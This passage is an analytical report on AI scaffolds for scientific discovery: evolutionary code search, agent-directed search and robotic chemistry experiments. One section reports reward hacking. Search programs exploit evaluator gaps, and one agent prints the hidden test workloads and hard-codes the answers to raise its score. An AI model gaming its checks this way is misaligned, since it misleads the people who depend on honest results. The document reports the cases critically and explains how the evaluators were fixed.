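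Self-research changed the agent's writing even more but had little effect on the range of strategies. Before the last round of one session, the agent carefully discussed three earlier experiments, made four predictions, and then replaced 200 of the 10,000 examples, swapping questions about book covers for questions about everyday photographs. The score rose to 33.3 from the session's previous best of 33.1. That gain was probably noise, because earlier in the session the score had moved by 0.8 when the agent kept the same strategy and changed only the random seed used to draw the examples.

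"Adapt papers" changed what the agent did. In the most successful session, the agent's first five adaptations all scored below that session's random selection. The agent then measured how badly the untrained model predicted each example and kept the examples with the largest errors, which brought the score to 33.7. Next it discarded examples whose answers were so hard to predict that they were probably garbled, and the score rose to 34.9. Published selection methods had scored 34.1 and 34.5 with ten times as much data.

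That was the best session, however, and the average for adapt papers was only 0.3 above the open prompt. Because the sessions varied so much, an experiment would need about 64 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that small, and the main comparison had three. OpenAI's agent Codex produced the same ranking (34.3 for adapt papers, 33.5 for the open prompt and 33.0 for self-research), which gives it some support. Both agents chose their best selections using the same eight tests that supplied the reported scores, so the kind of overfitting that Smith found could have inflated all of these scores.

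The fall under self-research is harder to explain by chance, but the reasoning requirement may not be the cause. Both heavy scaffolds also banned a list of simple strategies, and simple changes to the mix of sources had worked well under the open prompt. The self-research scaffold discouraged such changes without offering a replacement, while the adapt papers scaffold supplied published methods.

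### Supplying facts or prescribing thought

Both studies are relevant to the difference between two kinds of scaffold part. Some parts give the model information or feedback it lacks, such as a test result for each transcription factor. Others tell the model how to think, such as an instruction to write a hypothesis first. If the model already reasons about as well as it can, only the parts that add information or feedback should help.

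Smith's results fit this idea fairly well. Predictions, reconciliation and the causal model added no outside facts, and removing them did no visible harm, whereas removing detailed feedback hurt in one of two comparisons. The simulator add-on also fits, since it supplies vocabulary, documentation and error reports without changing the agent's loop. Ho and colleagues found that it raised scores on harder tasks for GEOS, a simulator of underground rock and fluids, from 0.720 to 0.789. Which part helped most depended on the mistakes agents made. The gate helped most with the fluid simulator OpenFOAM, where agents left out whole files, while the reference notes and search tool helped most with the molecular simulator LAMMPS, where agents chose wrong values.

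The data-curation results do not fit as well. The optional cards supplied information without a procedure and scored 33.6, about the same as the open prompt. Self-research imposed a procedure without the cards and scored 32.9. Adapt papers did both and scored 34.0. If we take the averages at face value, the cards added nothing when the agent could ignore them and 1.1 points when it had to follow a procedure. This is what we would expect if the cards and the procedure helped only in combination, but the two procedures also differed in other ways, and Kang and colleagues say that their design does not isolate a single cause.

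The agent also probably had the information on the cards already. The method behind the best selection dates from 2021, and agents with only light scaffolds often named that family of methods in their plans. The requirement to turn a paper into code may have drawn out a latent ability, much as the request for more tests did in the alien market. A procedure can therefore help without supplying facts, if it makes the model use an ability it already has.

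Prescribed thinking can help in other ways too. In Ming Liu's experiments on school mathematics, adding self-criticism to tool use raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 22% to 33%, and also adding the step-by-step format raised it to 43%. The samples had only 100 questions, and stronger models may need the help less.

The distinction is a reasonable guide to what to try first, but two studies are too few to establish it as a rule. Both studies gave agents a program that scored every attempt. An agent with such a program can find out that an idea is bad by testing it, so careful thought beforehand saves little. A chemist whose next experiment takes a week has much more to gain from a good prediction, and the cost of 111 million tokens would be very small compared with the cost of the laboratory work.

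## Searches scored by an automatic checker

If a program can score each attempt within seconds or minutes, a scaffold can make the thousands of attempts that an evolutionary search may need. Google DeepMind applied this kind of search to open mathematical problems with FunSearch in 2023, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented a more powerful successor in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). These results are among the easiest AI discoveries to verify, but it is much harder to work out how much of each came from the model, the evolutionary program or the person who set up the problem.

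### The loop, step by step

An AlphaEvolve user supplies written instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores code, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The starting program, or seed, is typically a naive solution. The evaluator is the verifier, but it returns a number instead of a pass or fail, so the search can rank imperfect programs.

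The scaffold then picks one or more stored programs as parents, mostly high scorers but with some weaker programs for variety. It writes a prompt containing the parents' code and the user's advice, and the model returns a modified program. The scaffold runs and scores this program and, if it is valid and good enough, stores it as a possible parent for later rounds. The model's weights never change, so earlier rounds affect later ones only through the stored programs and the prompts built from them.

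In a small example with two rounds, the task is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 26 so that no three are equally spaced, as 2, 5 and 8 are. Each program goes through the numbers in some order and keeps any number that does not complete an equally spaced triple. The model may change only the order.

| Round | Order in which the program tries the numbers | Numbers kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
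| Seed | 1 up to 26 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14 | 8 |
| 1 | 26 down to 1 | 13, 14, 16, 17, 22, 23, 25, 26 | 8 |
| 1 | Odd numbers upwards, then even numbers upwards | 1, 3, 7, 9, 18, 19, 21, 25, 26 | 9 |
| 2 | Odd numbers downwards, then even numbers upwards | 1, 2, 5, 7, 17, 19, 23, 25, 26 | 9 |
| 2 | Alternating between the ends: 1, 26, 2, 25 and so on | 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 17, 22, 23, 25, 26 | 10 |

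After the first round, the scaffold stores the program that scored 9 and uses it as a parent alongside the seed. One of the second-round programs is a small variation on that parent and doesn't improve the score. The other uses a different idea and scores 10. The largest possible score is 11, but the evaluator doesn't need that figure because it only counts the numbers and tests their spacing.

Real systems differ mainly in how they choose parents. Some run separate populations, called islands, and occasionally move programs between them. Another method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into categories, for example by length, and keeps the best in each. Both are meant to stop the pool of programs from filling up with near-copies of one early success.

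### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. This comparison comes from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including Terence Tao, 2025), which tests AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems.

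FunSearch is best known for finding new cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a multidimensional grid where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and no three points in the set lie on a line. Lines wrap around from 2 back to 0. The line through any two points contains exactly one other point, so a short program can check a cap set by going through every pair and confirming that the third point is not in the set.

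AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions to most of the 67 problems and improved on several. It found a general construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a geometry with finitely many points. Another Google system, Deep Think, derived a proof that the construction works and a formula for its size, and a third, AlphaProof, wrote the whole proof in Lean. This was a more demanding check than a score on a few examples, which would have shown only that the construction worked in those cases.

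For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode. The evolved program searches for a solution instead of writing one down directly. It has a time limit of, say, 100 seconds and is scored on the best object it finds. In the number puzzle, such a program might try thousands of random orders and return the longest list. One slow call to the model can thus start a fast computation that examines millions of candidates. This makes the search far more powerful, but it also means that the model may get credit for results that come largely from ordinary numerical optimisation.

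The same team tested how the choice of model and the amount of parallel computing affected AlphaEvolve, mostly on one problem about autocorrelation, or how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. Runs with 20 parallel threads beat the published record much sooner than runs with two, but used more model calls in total. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a strong one, but the strong one cost 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. By those figures, using the cheap model cost roughly a tenth as much overall. On a harder problem, about Nikodym sets, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the strong model sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in the cheap one, perhaps because weaker models add variety.

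### What experts put in first

Georgiev and colleagues took at most a few hours on average to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that guided it towards valid solutions. Setup is probably much quicker for problems that already have a clean numerical score than for those whose requirements become clear only when a search produces solutions that violate them.

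Expert advice in the prompt can decide whether a search succeeds. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports that, in the study of 67 problems, telling the system about a theorem or stating the problem well could determine whether a search improved a bound or got stuck.

Gideoni and colleagues tested the effect of advice with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt gives the best known sum, advises placing larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and names a suitable optimisation package. With this prompt, all three runs reached the bound its developers had published. With minimal advice, one of three did. If advice made no difference, four successes in six runs would include all three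 advised runs 20% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. But it illustrates how one system could appear more efficient than another because its developers wrote a better hint.

Changing the mathematical formulation had a larger effect. On the uncertainty inequality, a problem where a lower value is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and every method Gideoni and colleagues tried matched that result. They then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. Every method now reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. The people who reformulated the problem deserve most of the credit for that gain, since the choice of search program made no difference.

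### Simpler searches on the same budget

Comparing a model with random proposals can show how much the model contributed to a discovery. To test what the evolutionary program contributed, researchers keep the model and replace the elaborate search with a simple one. Gideoni and colleagues tried two simple searches. The first samples many independent programs from the model and keeps the best. The second generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully, and requests another batch. Neither search makes high-scoring programs more likely to be used as parents, which is supposed to be the point of evolution.

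On nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, each method had a $20 budget for Gemini 2.5 models. The second simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts could easily change if the test were repeated, but they provide no evidence that its extra components helped. ShinkaEvolve also took about ten hours per problem, while the simple methods took one to three.

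In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with 3.1 million model calls. They built 30 scaffolds from parts of two well-known systems, OpenEvolve (an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve) and the search component of TTT-Discover, and tested them on three mathematical problems with four open-weight models. The baseline was a greedy search that always modifies the best program so far. For each pairing of model and problem, every scaffold had the same number of calls.

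The full OpenEvolve design came last. The best scaffold changed the baseline only by choosing a parent at random from the whole history 20% of the time. Its *p*-value was 0.023, which would usually count as significant. But if none of 30 independent scaffolds were better than the baseline, there would be a 50% chance that at least one would do this well by luck. After correction for the number of comparisons, the *p*-value was 0.68.

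The study used only three problems and five runs per scaffold, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Its models were also fairly weak, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and it did not test AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its evolutionary system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched conditions, so the design of the scaffold may still matter. But this is weaker evidence than beating simple sampling would be, because OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve have themselves struggled to beat simple sampling.

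Gupta and colleagues also found that the ranking of runs at the halfway point was a good guide to their final ranking, so they simulated a practical way to deal with the uncertainty. The strategy starts 12 runs with various scaffolds, cuts them to five, two and then one as the search proceeds, and has the same total budget as five complete runs. Its average score was 85.75%, against 84.35% for five complete runs of the greedy baseline. Nearly nine tenths of that gain came from one of the three problems, so the strategy may help much less on others.

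### Letting the model plan the search

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a fixed program decides which earlier attempts the model sees. A capable model might make better decisions. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a coding agent, which can look up any past attempt in a database, run experiments, and decide whether to refine an idea or abandon it. When the agent gets stuck, or its history grows too long to keep rereading, it writes down a lesson and stops. A new agent then starts with an empty context and the same database.

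One test was to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible on a simulated chip. All five systems used Claude Opus 5 and the same evaluator. EvoX is an evolutionary system that can replace its own selection rules when progress stalls, and CORAL, like AgentDiscover, lets agents direct the search. The table gives the lowest cycle count each system had reached at each level of spending on the model.

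| System | After $25 | After $50 | After $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 976 | 960 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,187 |

Spending four times as much reduced the number of cycles by 6% to 12%, depending on the system. At $25, AgentDiscover already needed 24% fewer cycles than ShinkaEvolve, so the choice of system mattered more than the budget in this range. In five past programming contests, again with the same model and equal spending, AgentDiscover had the best score in four and CORAL had the best score in the fifth.

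These are single runs, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues advise caution about small margins. CORAL also handed the search over to the agent but finished behind EvoX on the chip results, so those results don't show that handing it over is enough. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL to better management of the agent's context. Across their experiments, starting a fresh agent after a stall made improvement more likely, which supports the earlier suggestion that a scaffold should restart a doubtful run with an empty history. Running four agents in parallel found good solutions sooner but gave no clear benefit for the same money, much like AlphaEvolve's extra threads.

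AgentDiscover can also use a second agent that reads the records of past sessions and writes advice for the next one. In 15 paired comparisons, a new agent with this advice beat the previous best score within two attempts 73% of the time, compared with 33% without it. But the adviser was a stronger Claude model than the searcher, Claude Haiku 4.5, so some of the benefit may have come from the stronger model's knowledge. The same may be true of the scaffolds Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for GPT-5-mini.

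Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, built a similar system called ReASearch and measured how much performance it lost without two of its parts: its memory, which holds a file of lessons and a record of the search, and the tool that lets the agent run Python code for its own analysis. The last column shows results for a rival system in which a fixed program controls the search. The rival was AdaEvolve for the puzzles and the geometry problem, and GEPA for the other two tasks, which aimed to improve another model's prompt.

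| Task | Full ReASearch | Without memory | Without Python | Rival system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, accuracy | 50.0% | 39.2% | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Prompts for command-line tasks, accuracy | 53.3% | 48.2% | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Prompts for competition mathematics, accuracy | 52.0% | 49.3% | 51.3% | 50.7% |
| Heilbronn problem with 15 points, smallest triangle | 0.0203 | 0.0162 | 0.0175 | 0.0098 |

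Python mattered most for the puzzles, where the agent could test a guessed rule against the examples before submitting it. Memory mattered most for improving prompts, which required the agent to read long records of another model's mistakes. The Heilbronn problem asks for points in a square, placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Over the five sizes tested, the average area fell by about the same amount without memory (12%) as without Python (11%). Li and colleagues write that losing Python hurt slightly more, which these figures do not support. They removed one part at a time, so each may have partly made up for the loss of the other.

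On the puzzles and the Heilbronn problem, ReASearch beat AdaEvolve by a wide margin, even with one of its components removed. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the same limit on calls to the official evaluator. But the limit did not cover Python runs, which made up more than 70% of ReASearch's tool calls in this kind of task. On the Heilbronn problem, an agent can calculate triangle areas in Python as easily as the evaluator can, so ReASearch could test many arrangements without using up its evaluator calls. This is an advantage of giving an agent tools, but it makes the comparison a poor measure of how well the agent plans.

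The agents' success is compatible with the poor results for elaborate scaffolds. A planner needs to understand why an attempt failed, and Claude Opus 5 is much more capable than the small models Gupta and colleagues used. But AgentDiscover and ReASearch were mainly compared with other elaborate systems, including OpenEvolve, which came last in Gupta and colleagues' ranking. A comparison with simple repeated sampling, using the same model and budget, would better test whether planning helps.

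### When the checker rewards the wrong thing

A search finds whatever scores well, including answers that exploit mistakes in the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator for the number puzzle tested the spacing but did not check that every number was at most 26. The seed program could keep adding numbers up to 41 and score 16, well above the true maximum. The more attempts a search makes, the more likely it is to find such a mistake. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier a critical component of AlphaEvolve.

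Farahbakhsh and colleagues found several gaps in evaluators that earlier researchers had used to compare systems. One task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it faster by reusing repeated text. The evaluator did not check that the output contained the original rows. A program that threw away the table and returned one long row repeated many times scored 0.994, while the best legitimate solution scored 0.737.

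Another task was to predict how to balance work across processors. The evaluator scored each program on future workloads that should have been secret, but some programs read the file that contained them. The agent also discovered that it would see whatever its programs printed. Since every evaluation used the same workloads, it had one program print its inputs, then wrote the right answers into later programs. This raised the score from 0.153 to 0.201. The remedy was to run each program where it could not reach the private data and to stop returning its printed output to the agent.

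In one task, programs had to recover a clean signal from a noisy one. The original evaluator did not check the length of the output, and a program that returned only two data points scored 0.926. After Farahbakhsh and colleagues fixed this, AgentDiscover scored 0.795 and the other four systems scored between 0.729 and 0.779. But the scoring formula rewards smoothness, and all five systems scored higher than the true signal, which scores 0.727. The team kept the formula so that its scores would be comparable with earlier work, but a scientist who wanted the signal would have no reason to prefer AgentDiscover.

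A noisy evaluator can also mislead a search. Gideoni and colleagues had search systems design small scaffolds for competition mathematics and score each one on about 100 answers. If 50 designs are equally good and each score has a random error of 4 percentage points, the highest-scoring one will look about 9 points better than it is. All the searches, including independent sampling, chose designs whose accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions. These designs did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the majority answer. Retesting the most promising designs on more questions before choosing one largely solved the problem.

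### Finding an answer and discovering one

Even a perfect evaluator gives a copied solution the same score as an original one, and models can remember published work or look it up, as GPT-5 did with the ten Erdős problems. Finding a forgotten proof is useful to mathematicians, but it is evidence of skill at retrieval rather than at proving new results.

Gideoni and colleagues reduced this risk by using models whose training data ended in January 2025, several months before the AlphaEvolve results came out. The training data could still have included the older work behind those results. Farahbakhsh and colleagues switched off web access in most of their experiments and told the agent not to look up other results.

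As an exception, AgentDiscover had web access on two autocorrelation problems, and it set its main mathematical record on the first. It reached a bound of 1.50274, where lower is better, compared with 1.50282 for CORAL, which also had web access, and 1.50287 for TTT-Discover. AgentDiscover's bound ranked first on a public leaderboard on 3 October 2026. The agent cannot have copied the result, since it beats every earlier entry, but it may have started from a published construction and improved it by less than one part in 10,000. Only the trace of the run could show how much of the construction was new, because the score would be the same either way.

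It is also unclear how much evolution contributed to AlphaEvolve's result on the kissing number in 11 dimensions. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can all touch a central one without overlapping, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. A program can confirm this by measuring the distance between each of the 175,528 pairs of sphere centres. In Gideoni and colleagues' $20 experiments, both simple methods reached only 438, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. This is the widest gap between AlphaEvolve and simple search on any of the nine problems, so evolution may have helped here. But AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and was probably much higher, and it probably had more expert advice too. Testing simple sampling with the same model, budget and advice would show how much of the gap was due to evolution.

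## Two chemical discoveries made with a robotic laboratory

A computer can check a cap set in seconds, but chemists have to test a new reaction by mixing the ingredients and measuring what forms, because no program can reliably predict whether it will work. The nearest thing to an automatic checker is high-throughput experimentation, in which robots run hundreds or thousands of very small reactions in parallel. Molecule.one, a company based in Warsaw and San Francisco, has a laboratory of this kind, directed by an AI system called Maria. In 2026 the company connected Maria to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and later to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and each pairing led to a chemical result that the companies describe as new.

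Language models had controlled laboratory robots before, but people had told them what to make. Coscientist, the Carnegie Mellon system from 2023, chose the ingredients for two well-known reactions from a plate of stock solutions. It used the wrong name for a heating module function in its robot program, then searched the manual and corrected the mistake. People moved the plates by hand but made no decisions during the run. ChemCrow, another GPT-4 system from 2023, planned and ran the syntheses of an insect repellent and three known catalysts. The 2026 projects gave the models more freedom to choose the problem.

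### A reaction that wastes its ingredients

The OpenAI project concerned Chan–Lam coupling, which uses copper to join a nitrogen atom to a carbon atom, usually one in a ring. One ingredient contains the nitrogen, and the other is a boronic acid, which has a boron group attached to the carbon. The copper replaces that group with the nitrogen. It gains electrons in the process, and an oxidant, usually oxygen from the air, has to remove them before the copper can react again.

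Drug chemists would like the reaction to work well on primary sulfonamides, in which a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens is attached to a sulfur group. Sulfonamides occur in antimicrobials, diuretics and cancer drugs. Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues explain in *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, the preprint on the result, that the sulfur group pulls electrons away from the nitrogen and makes it slow to react. The boronic acid can also lose its boron group to oxidation and turn into a phenol, which can then use up more boronic acid. This side reaction is called oxidative deboronation. Adding a strong oxidant to keep the copper working may therefore also destroy the boronic acid.

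### From thousands of proposals to four

The first prompt dates from 4 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026). Scientists who worked with Maria wrote the prompts, and a scaffold had GPT-5.4 generate and rank thousands of research proposals. Chemists read the few that ranked highest and chose four for the laboratory.

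OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* explains that people asked the model whether a given strategy could improve a given class of reaction, for instance whether Chan–Lam coupling could be made to work on more ingredients. People therefore named the reaction and a general way to improve it, while the model chose sulfonamides and the chemistry to test on them, which is still a much bigger choice than Coscientist had. Molecule.one's home page, *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, suggests a more open goal than the prompts set, because it credits GPT-5.4 and Maria with picking the research area.

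The same document, a rewritten summary rather than a full trace, follows the winning proposal, OAI-M1-03, through three phases. It is therefore better evidence for the order of the model's ideas than for how the model weighed them. GPT-5.4 began with environmentally friendly solvents, then considered boric acid as an additive. It first set sulfonamides aside because their products might be hard to identify, but returned to them after finding a study by Gandhi, Doyle and colleagues of 3,904 reactions, in which results varied greatly between sulfonamides. By the end of the first phase, it planned to test boric acid together with fluoride.

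The chemists then suggested keeping the same ingredients but exploring different reaction conditions. GPT-5.4 considered copper salts, bases, oxidants and ligands (molecules that bind to the copper and change its behaviour), and chose to compare oxidants. After this second phase, the chemists suggested keeping the plan's structure and refining small details.

These comments were short, but the first one changed the outcome. The plan that the chemists read at the end of the first phase did not include TEMPO, the additive that eventually worked. The chemists judged that the search should continue in another direction, and this helped much as the instruction to run more tests helped the models in the alien market. As far as the summary shows, they did not mention oxidants or supply any other chemical fact.

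### A candidate that the model doubted

TEMPO is a stable molecule with an unpaired electron, and chemists often use it as a mild oxidant. It first appears in the second phase of OpenAI's rewritten version of the model's reasoning, as "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter", meaning that the reaction's response to TEMPO might show whether free radicals took part. TEMPO was not among the six oxidants in the plan at the end of that phase. It came back in the third phase, when GPT-5.4 dropped hydrogen peroxide and a salt called Oxone because they could make very small reactions unreliable.

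This differs in tone from the preprint, where Rzymkowski and colleagues introduce TEMPO as a promising candidate from the start. Although an AI model proposed the study, the preprint never mentions GPT-5.4 or Maria and presents the reasoning as the human team's.

The experiments also differed considerably from the model's plan. A late draft called for one molecule of TEMPO to every five of sulfonamide, with copper at 1% of the amount of sulfonamide. The condition tables in the supporting information to *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings* show that the laboratory used equal amounts of TEMPO and sulfonamide in its first round, with copper at 10% to 40%. The list again included hydrogen peroxide and Oxone. The draft proposed testing 500 pairs of ingredients under ten conditions, but the laboratory tested 96 pairs under 53.

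OpenAI writes that Maria turned the proposal into experiments and that people made small corrections. The largest correction was to avoid the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide, which might have reacted with the stronger oxidants. It is unclear from the published accounts who raised the dose of TEMPO. Yields generally rose with the dose, so the smaller amount might have produced an effect too weak to attract attention. Maria, or one of the chemists, may therefore deserve part of the credit given to GPT-5.4.

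### What 10,080 reactions found

In the first round, the robots tested every possible pair of 12 sulfonamides and 8 boronic acids, along with ten oxidants, in 5,088 reactions of about 29 microlitres each, less than a drop. With copper at 10% and no added oxidant, the mean yield was 12.2% under the best conditions found. Adding TEMPO raised it to 19.6%. Two other oxidants made little difference, and the remaining seven lowered the yield. The model had named one of those seven, benzoquinone, as one of the two oxidants most likely to help, so its main prediction was largely wrong.

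GPT-5.4 then reanalysed the data and proposed a second round of 4,992 reactions, which varied the amounts of TEMPO and copper, the temperature and other conditions. The best combination used copper at 20% and two molecules of TEMPO per molecule of sulfonamide. The table compares it with the reaction without TEMPO.

| Measure | Without TEMPO | With TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimated yield | 16.6% | 25.2% |
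| Pairs with a yield above 30% | 15 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Mean oxidative deboronation | 37.3% | 30.2% |

The average improved for seven of the eight boronic acids and ten of the twelve sulfonamides. 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, a cheaper relative of TEMPO, did about as well in a direct comparison and washes out more easily with water. TEMPO also reduced the loss of boronic acid, which may be why it helps, although Rzymkowski and colleagues say the mechanism needs more study.

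A mean yield of 25% is still low. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, told R&D World that yields at this tiny scale tend to be lower than in larger reactions. Chemists therefore repeated 14 pairs by hand in ordinary vials, at nearly 200 times the volume. TEMPO increased the amount of product in 11 of them and more than doubled it in eight.

Four of the 14 pairs are weak evidence, because the team chose them from pairs that had given fairly high yields with TEMPO. One of these four rose from a 36% yield to 99%, while another fell from 49% to 42%. The other ten pairs are a better test, since nine of their boronic acids had not appeared in the robotic screens. Yields improved for eight of the ten. If TEMPO made no difference and each yield were equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would improve about 5% of the time.

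Among those ten boronic acids, TEMPO helped with all seven that had electron-poor rings but only one of the three that had electron-rich rings. In one of the electron-rich cases, it reduced the amount of product by about three quarters. The robotic screens had also shown the largest gains for electron-poor boronic acids. This pattern is more persuasive than the count, and a chemist can use it to decide when the additive is worth trying.

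### What the volume of experiments contributed

Stan Jastrzębski, who led Molecule.one's side of the project, calls the discovery "engineered serendipity" in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* (2026). By his account, GPT-5.4 predicted that TEMPO was unlikely to help, and TEMPO's benefit showed up because the lab ran so many experiments. He thinks that with fewer reactions available, the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and never found the effect. This is plausible, since one version of the plan had already omitted TEMPO.

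A chemist who ran three reactions every day would need about nine years to run 10,080. Finding the effect required fewer. TEMPO appeared in six of the first round's 53 sets of conditions, which accounted for 576 reactions. Testing all 96 pairs once with each of the ten oxidants and once without any would have taken 1,056 reactions, about a tenth of the total but still almost a year of work for the same chemist. The robots made it easy to include a candidate that nobody expected much from.

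They also made it possible to test each candidate on many pairs. When Patrick Lam and colleagues tried TEMPO in their early work on the reaction, it beat oxygen only occasionally, and they had few examples of each type of ingredient. Air became the standard oxidant. A chemist who tested TEMPO on just the two electron-rich boronic acids that did worse with it at the bench would have had good reason to give up on it.

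How much credit the model deserves depends on how unusual its suggestion was. TEMPO is a familiar laboratory oxidant, so a chemist who had already decided to screen ten oxidants on sulfonamides might well have included it. One of the ten worked, so a random choice from a standard list could have succeeded. The harder step was probably deciding to run a large screen of oxidants on these ingredients, and GPT-5.4 made that decision after the chemists had sent it back to look for new conditions. Jastrzębski goes further and credits the model with connecting TEMPO's use in other oxidations to its role as a probe for radicals, though he also finds some of the model's chemical reasoning unclear or simplistic.

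Of the three other proposals that the chemists chose, two held up in experiments and one did not, according to OpenAI, which was still analysing the results in June. Three successes in four is a good rate, and it suggests that the ranking and the chemists' choice had removed most of the weak proposals before the laboratory tested any. The effects of the ranking and the chemists' choice cannot be separated, because nobody tested a sample of the proposals that the chemists rejected.

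In the terms used earlier, the result is a set of better conditions for a known reaction, though Tim Cernak, a chemist at the University of Michigan, calls it a "new reaction" in OpenAI's announcement. Rzymkowski and colleagues cite Lam's early experiments and two later studies that used TEMPO or a close relative in Chan–Lam coupling. They claim only to be the first to report that TEMPO improves the coupling of primary sulfonamides. Four outside chemists reviewed the preprint for OpenAI and supported its claim to novelty. The preprint thanks four chemists for comments, including Cernak, Lam and Abigail Doyle, whose team's 3,904 reactions had supplied the starting conditions.

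### Deleting a nitrogen atom in one pot

Google DeepMind and Molecule.one gave Gemini 4 Argon and Maria a more open-ended task. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes the task as exploring promising reagents for a new reaction and developing a one-pot protocol, in which every step happens in the same container. pln-pskov.ru's *ИИ и роботизированная лаборатория за месяц открыли новую химическую реакцию* dates the start of the work to 2 October 2026. Within three days, the system had an idea and a detailed plan.

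The idea was to link two common building blocks, an amine and an aldehyde, through a bond between carbon atoms. The first step, reductive amination, attaches the amine's nitrogen to a carbon of the aldehyde, so that the nitrogen sits between two carbon atoms. The next step, nitrogen deletion, removes the nitrogen and joins the two carbons directly.

Both steps were already known. Reductive amination is a standard method, and Mark Levin's group at the University of Chicago published a reagent for nitrogen deletion in 2021. According to Chemistry World, that reagent expels the nitrogen as gas and seems to leave two carbon radicals, which combine before they can drift apart. At least one of the carbons needs a neighbouring group that stabilises a radical, or other reactions take over. Gemini and Maria proposed running the two steps in one pot. This would save chemists from isolating the intermediate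 product, but everything left over from the first step would still be present during the second.

On 12 October Maria took half an hour to write a programme of 384 experiments. Chemists adjusted the programme and the robots ran it. The intermediates were expected to lose their nitrogen, but they did not. After further checks, the chemists found that two ingredients present in nearly all 384 experiments were incompatible. The chemists and the AI systems had both worked on the plan, but neither had noticed this beforehand.

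This failure shows that running more experiments does not help when they all fail for the same reason. The oxidant screen succeeded because it varied the ingredient that turned out to matter. The 384 experiments nearly all used the same faulty combination of ingredients. If a quarter of them had left out one of the two ingredients, the team would have had 96 experiments without the faulty combination. A trial run of a dozen reactions might have exposed the problem before the robots used up the rest of the material.

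One experiment in the system's programme left out the troublesome ingredient, and it worked. Working with Gemini and Maria, the chemists based another series on it, in which they replaced the ingredient and changed other conditions. This time 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In a final series, six of seven one-pot reactions gave the intended product.

The rise from 39% to 86% may be weak evidence of how reliable the process is. Six successes in seven reactions are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 42% to over 99%. The rate also depends on how the team chose the seven. If they picked pairs that had worked in the previous series, a high rate is unsurprising. By 1 November they had concluded that the process worked on a broad range of starting materials, and they described it in a preprint. They also reported that the AI had misread some of the scientific papers it cited, so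 a chemist using its references would need to check them.

### Thirty-nine compounds without an exact match

The team used the process, which it calls G-M1-001-RA, to make 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, according to Inc. Russia. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* identifies the catalogues as Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. Such catalogues list billions of molecules, most of which suppliers have never made but expect to be able to make to order, using stock ingredients and reactions they trust.

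A missing molecule is therefore probably one that the suppliers' usual methods do not produce. Such molecules are useful to a drug company that wants structures it cannot order. But someone may already have made them, because a catalogue lists only what is for sale. For the TEMPO result, Molecule.one searched CAS SciFinder, a database of published chemistry, and a claim that the 39 compounds are new would need a similar search. A catalogue may also contain a nearly identical molecule that would serve the same purpose.

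The catalogue search also doesn't show whether the process is new, because a chemist could make many unlisted compounds by an old reaction that the suppliers don't use. A more informative comparison would run the same search on compounds made by amination and nitrogen deletion in separate steps. If about three quarters of those were also missing, the catalogue result would reflect the type of molecule more than the one-pot method.

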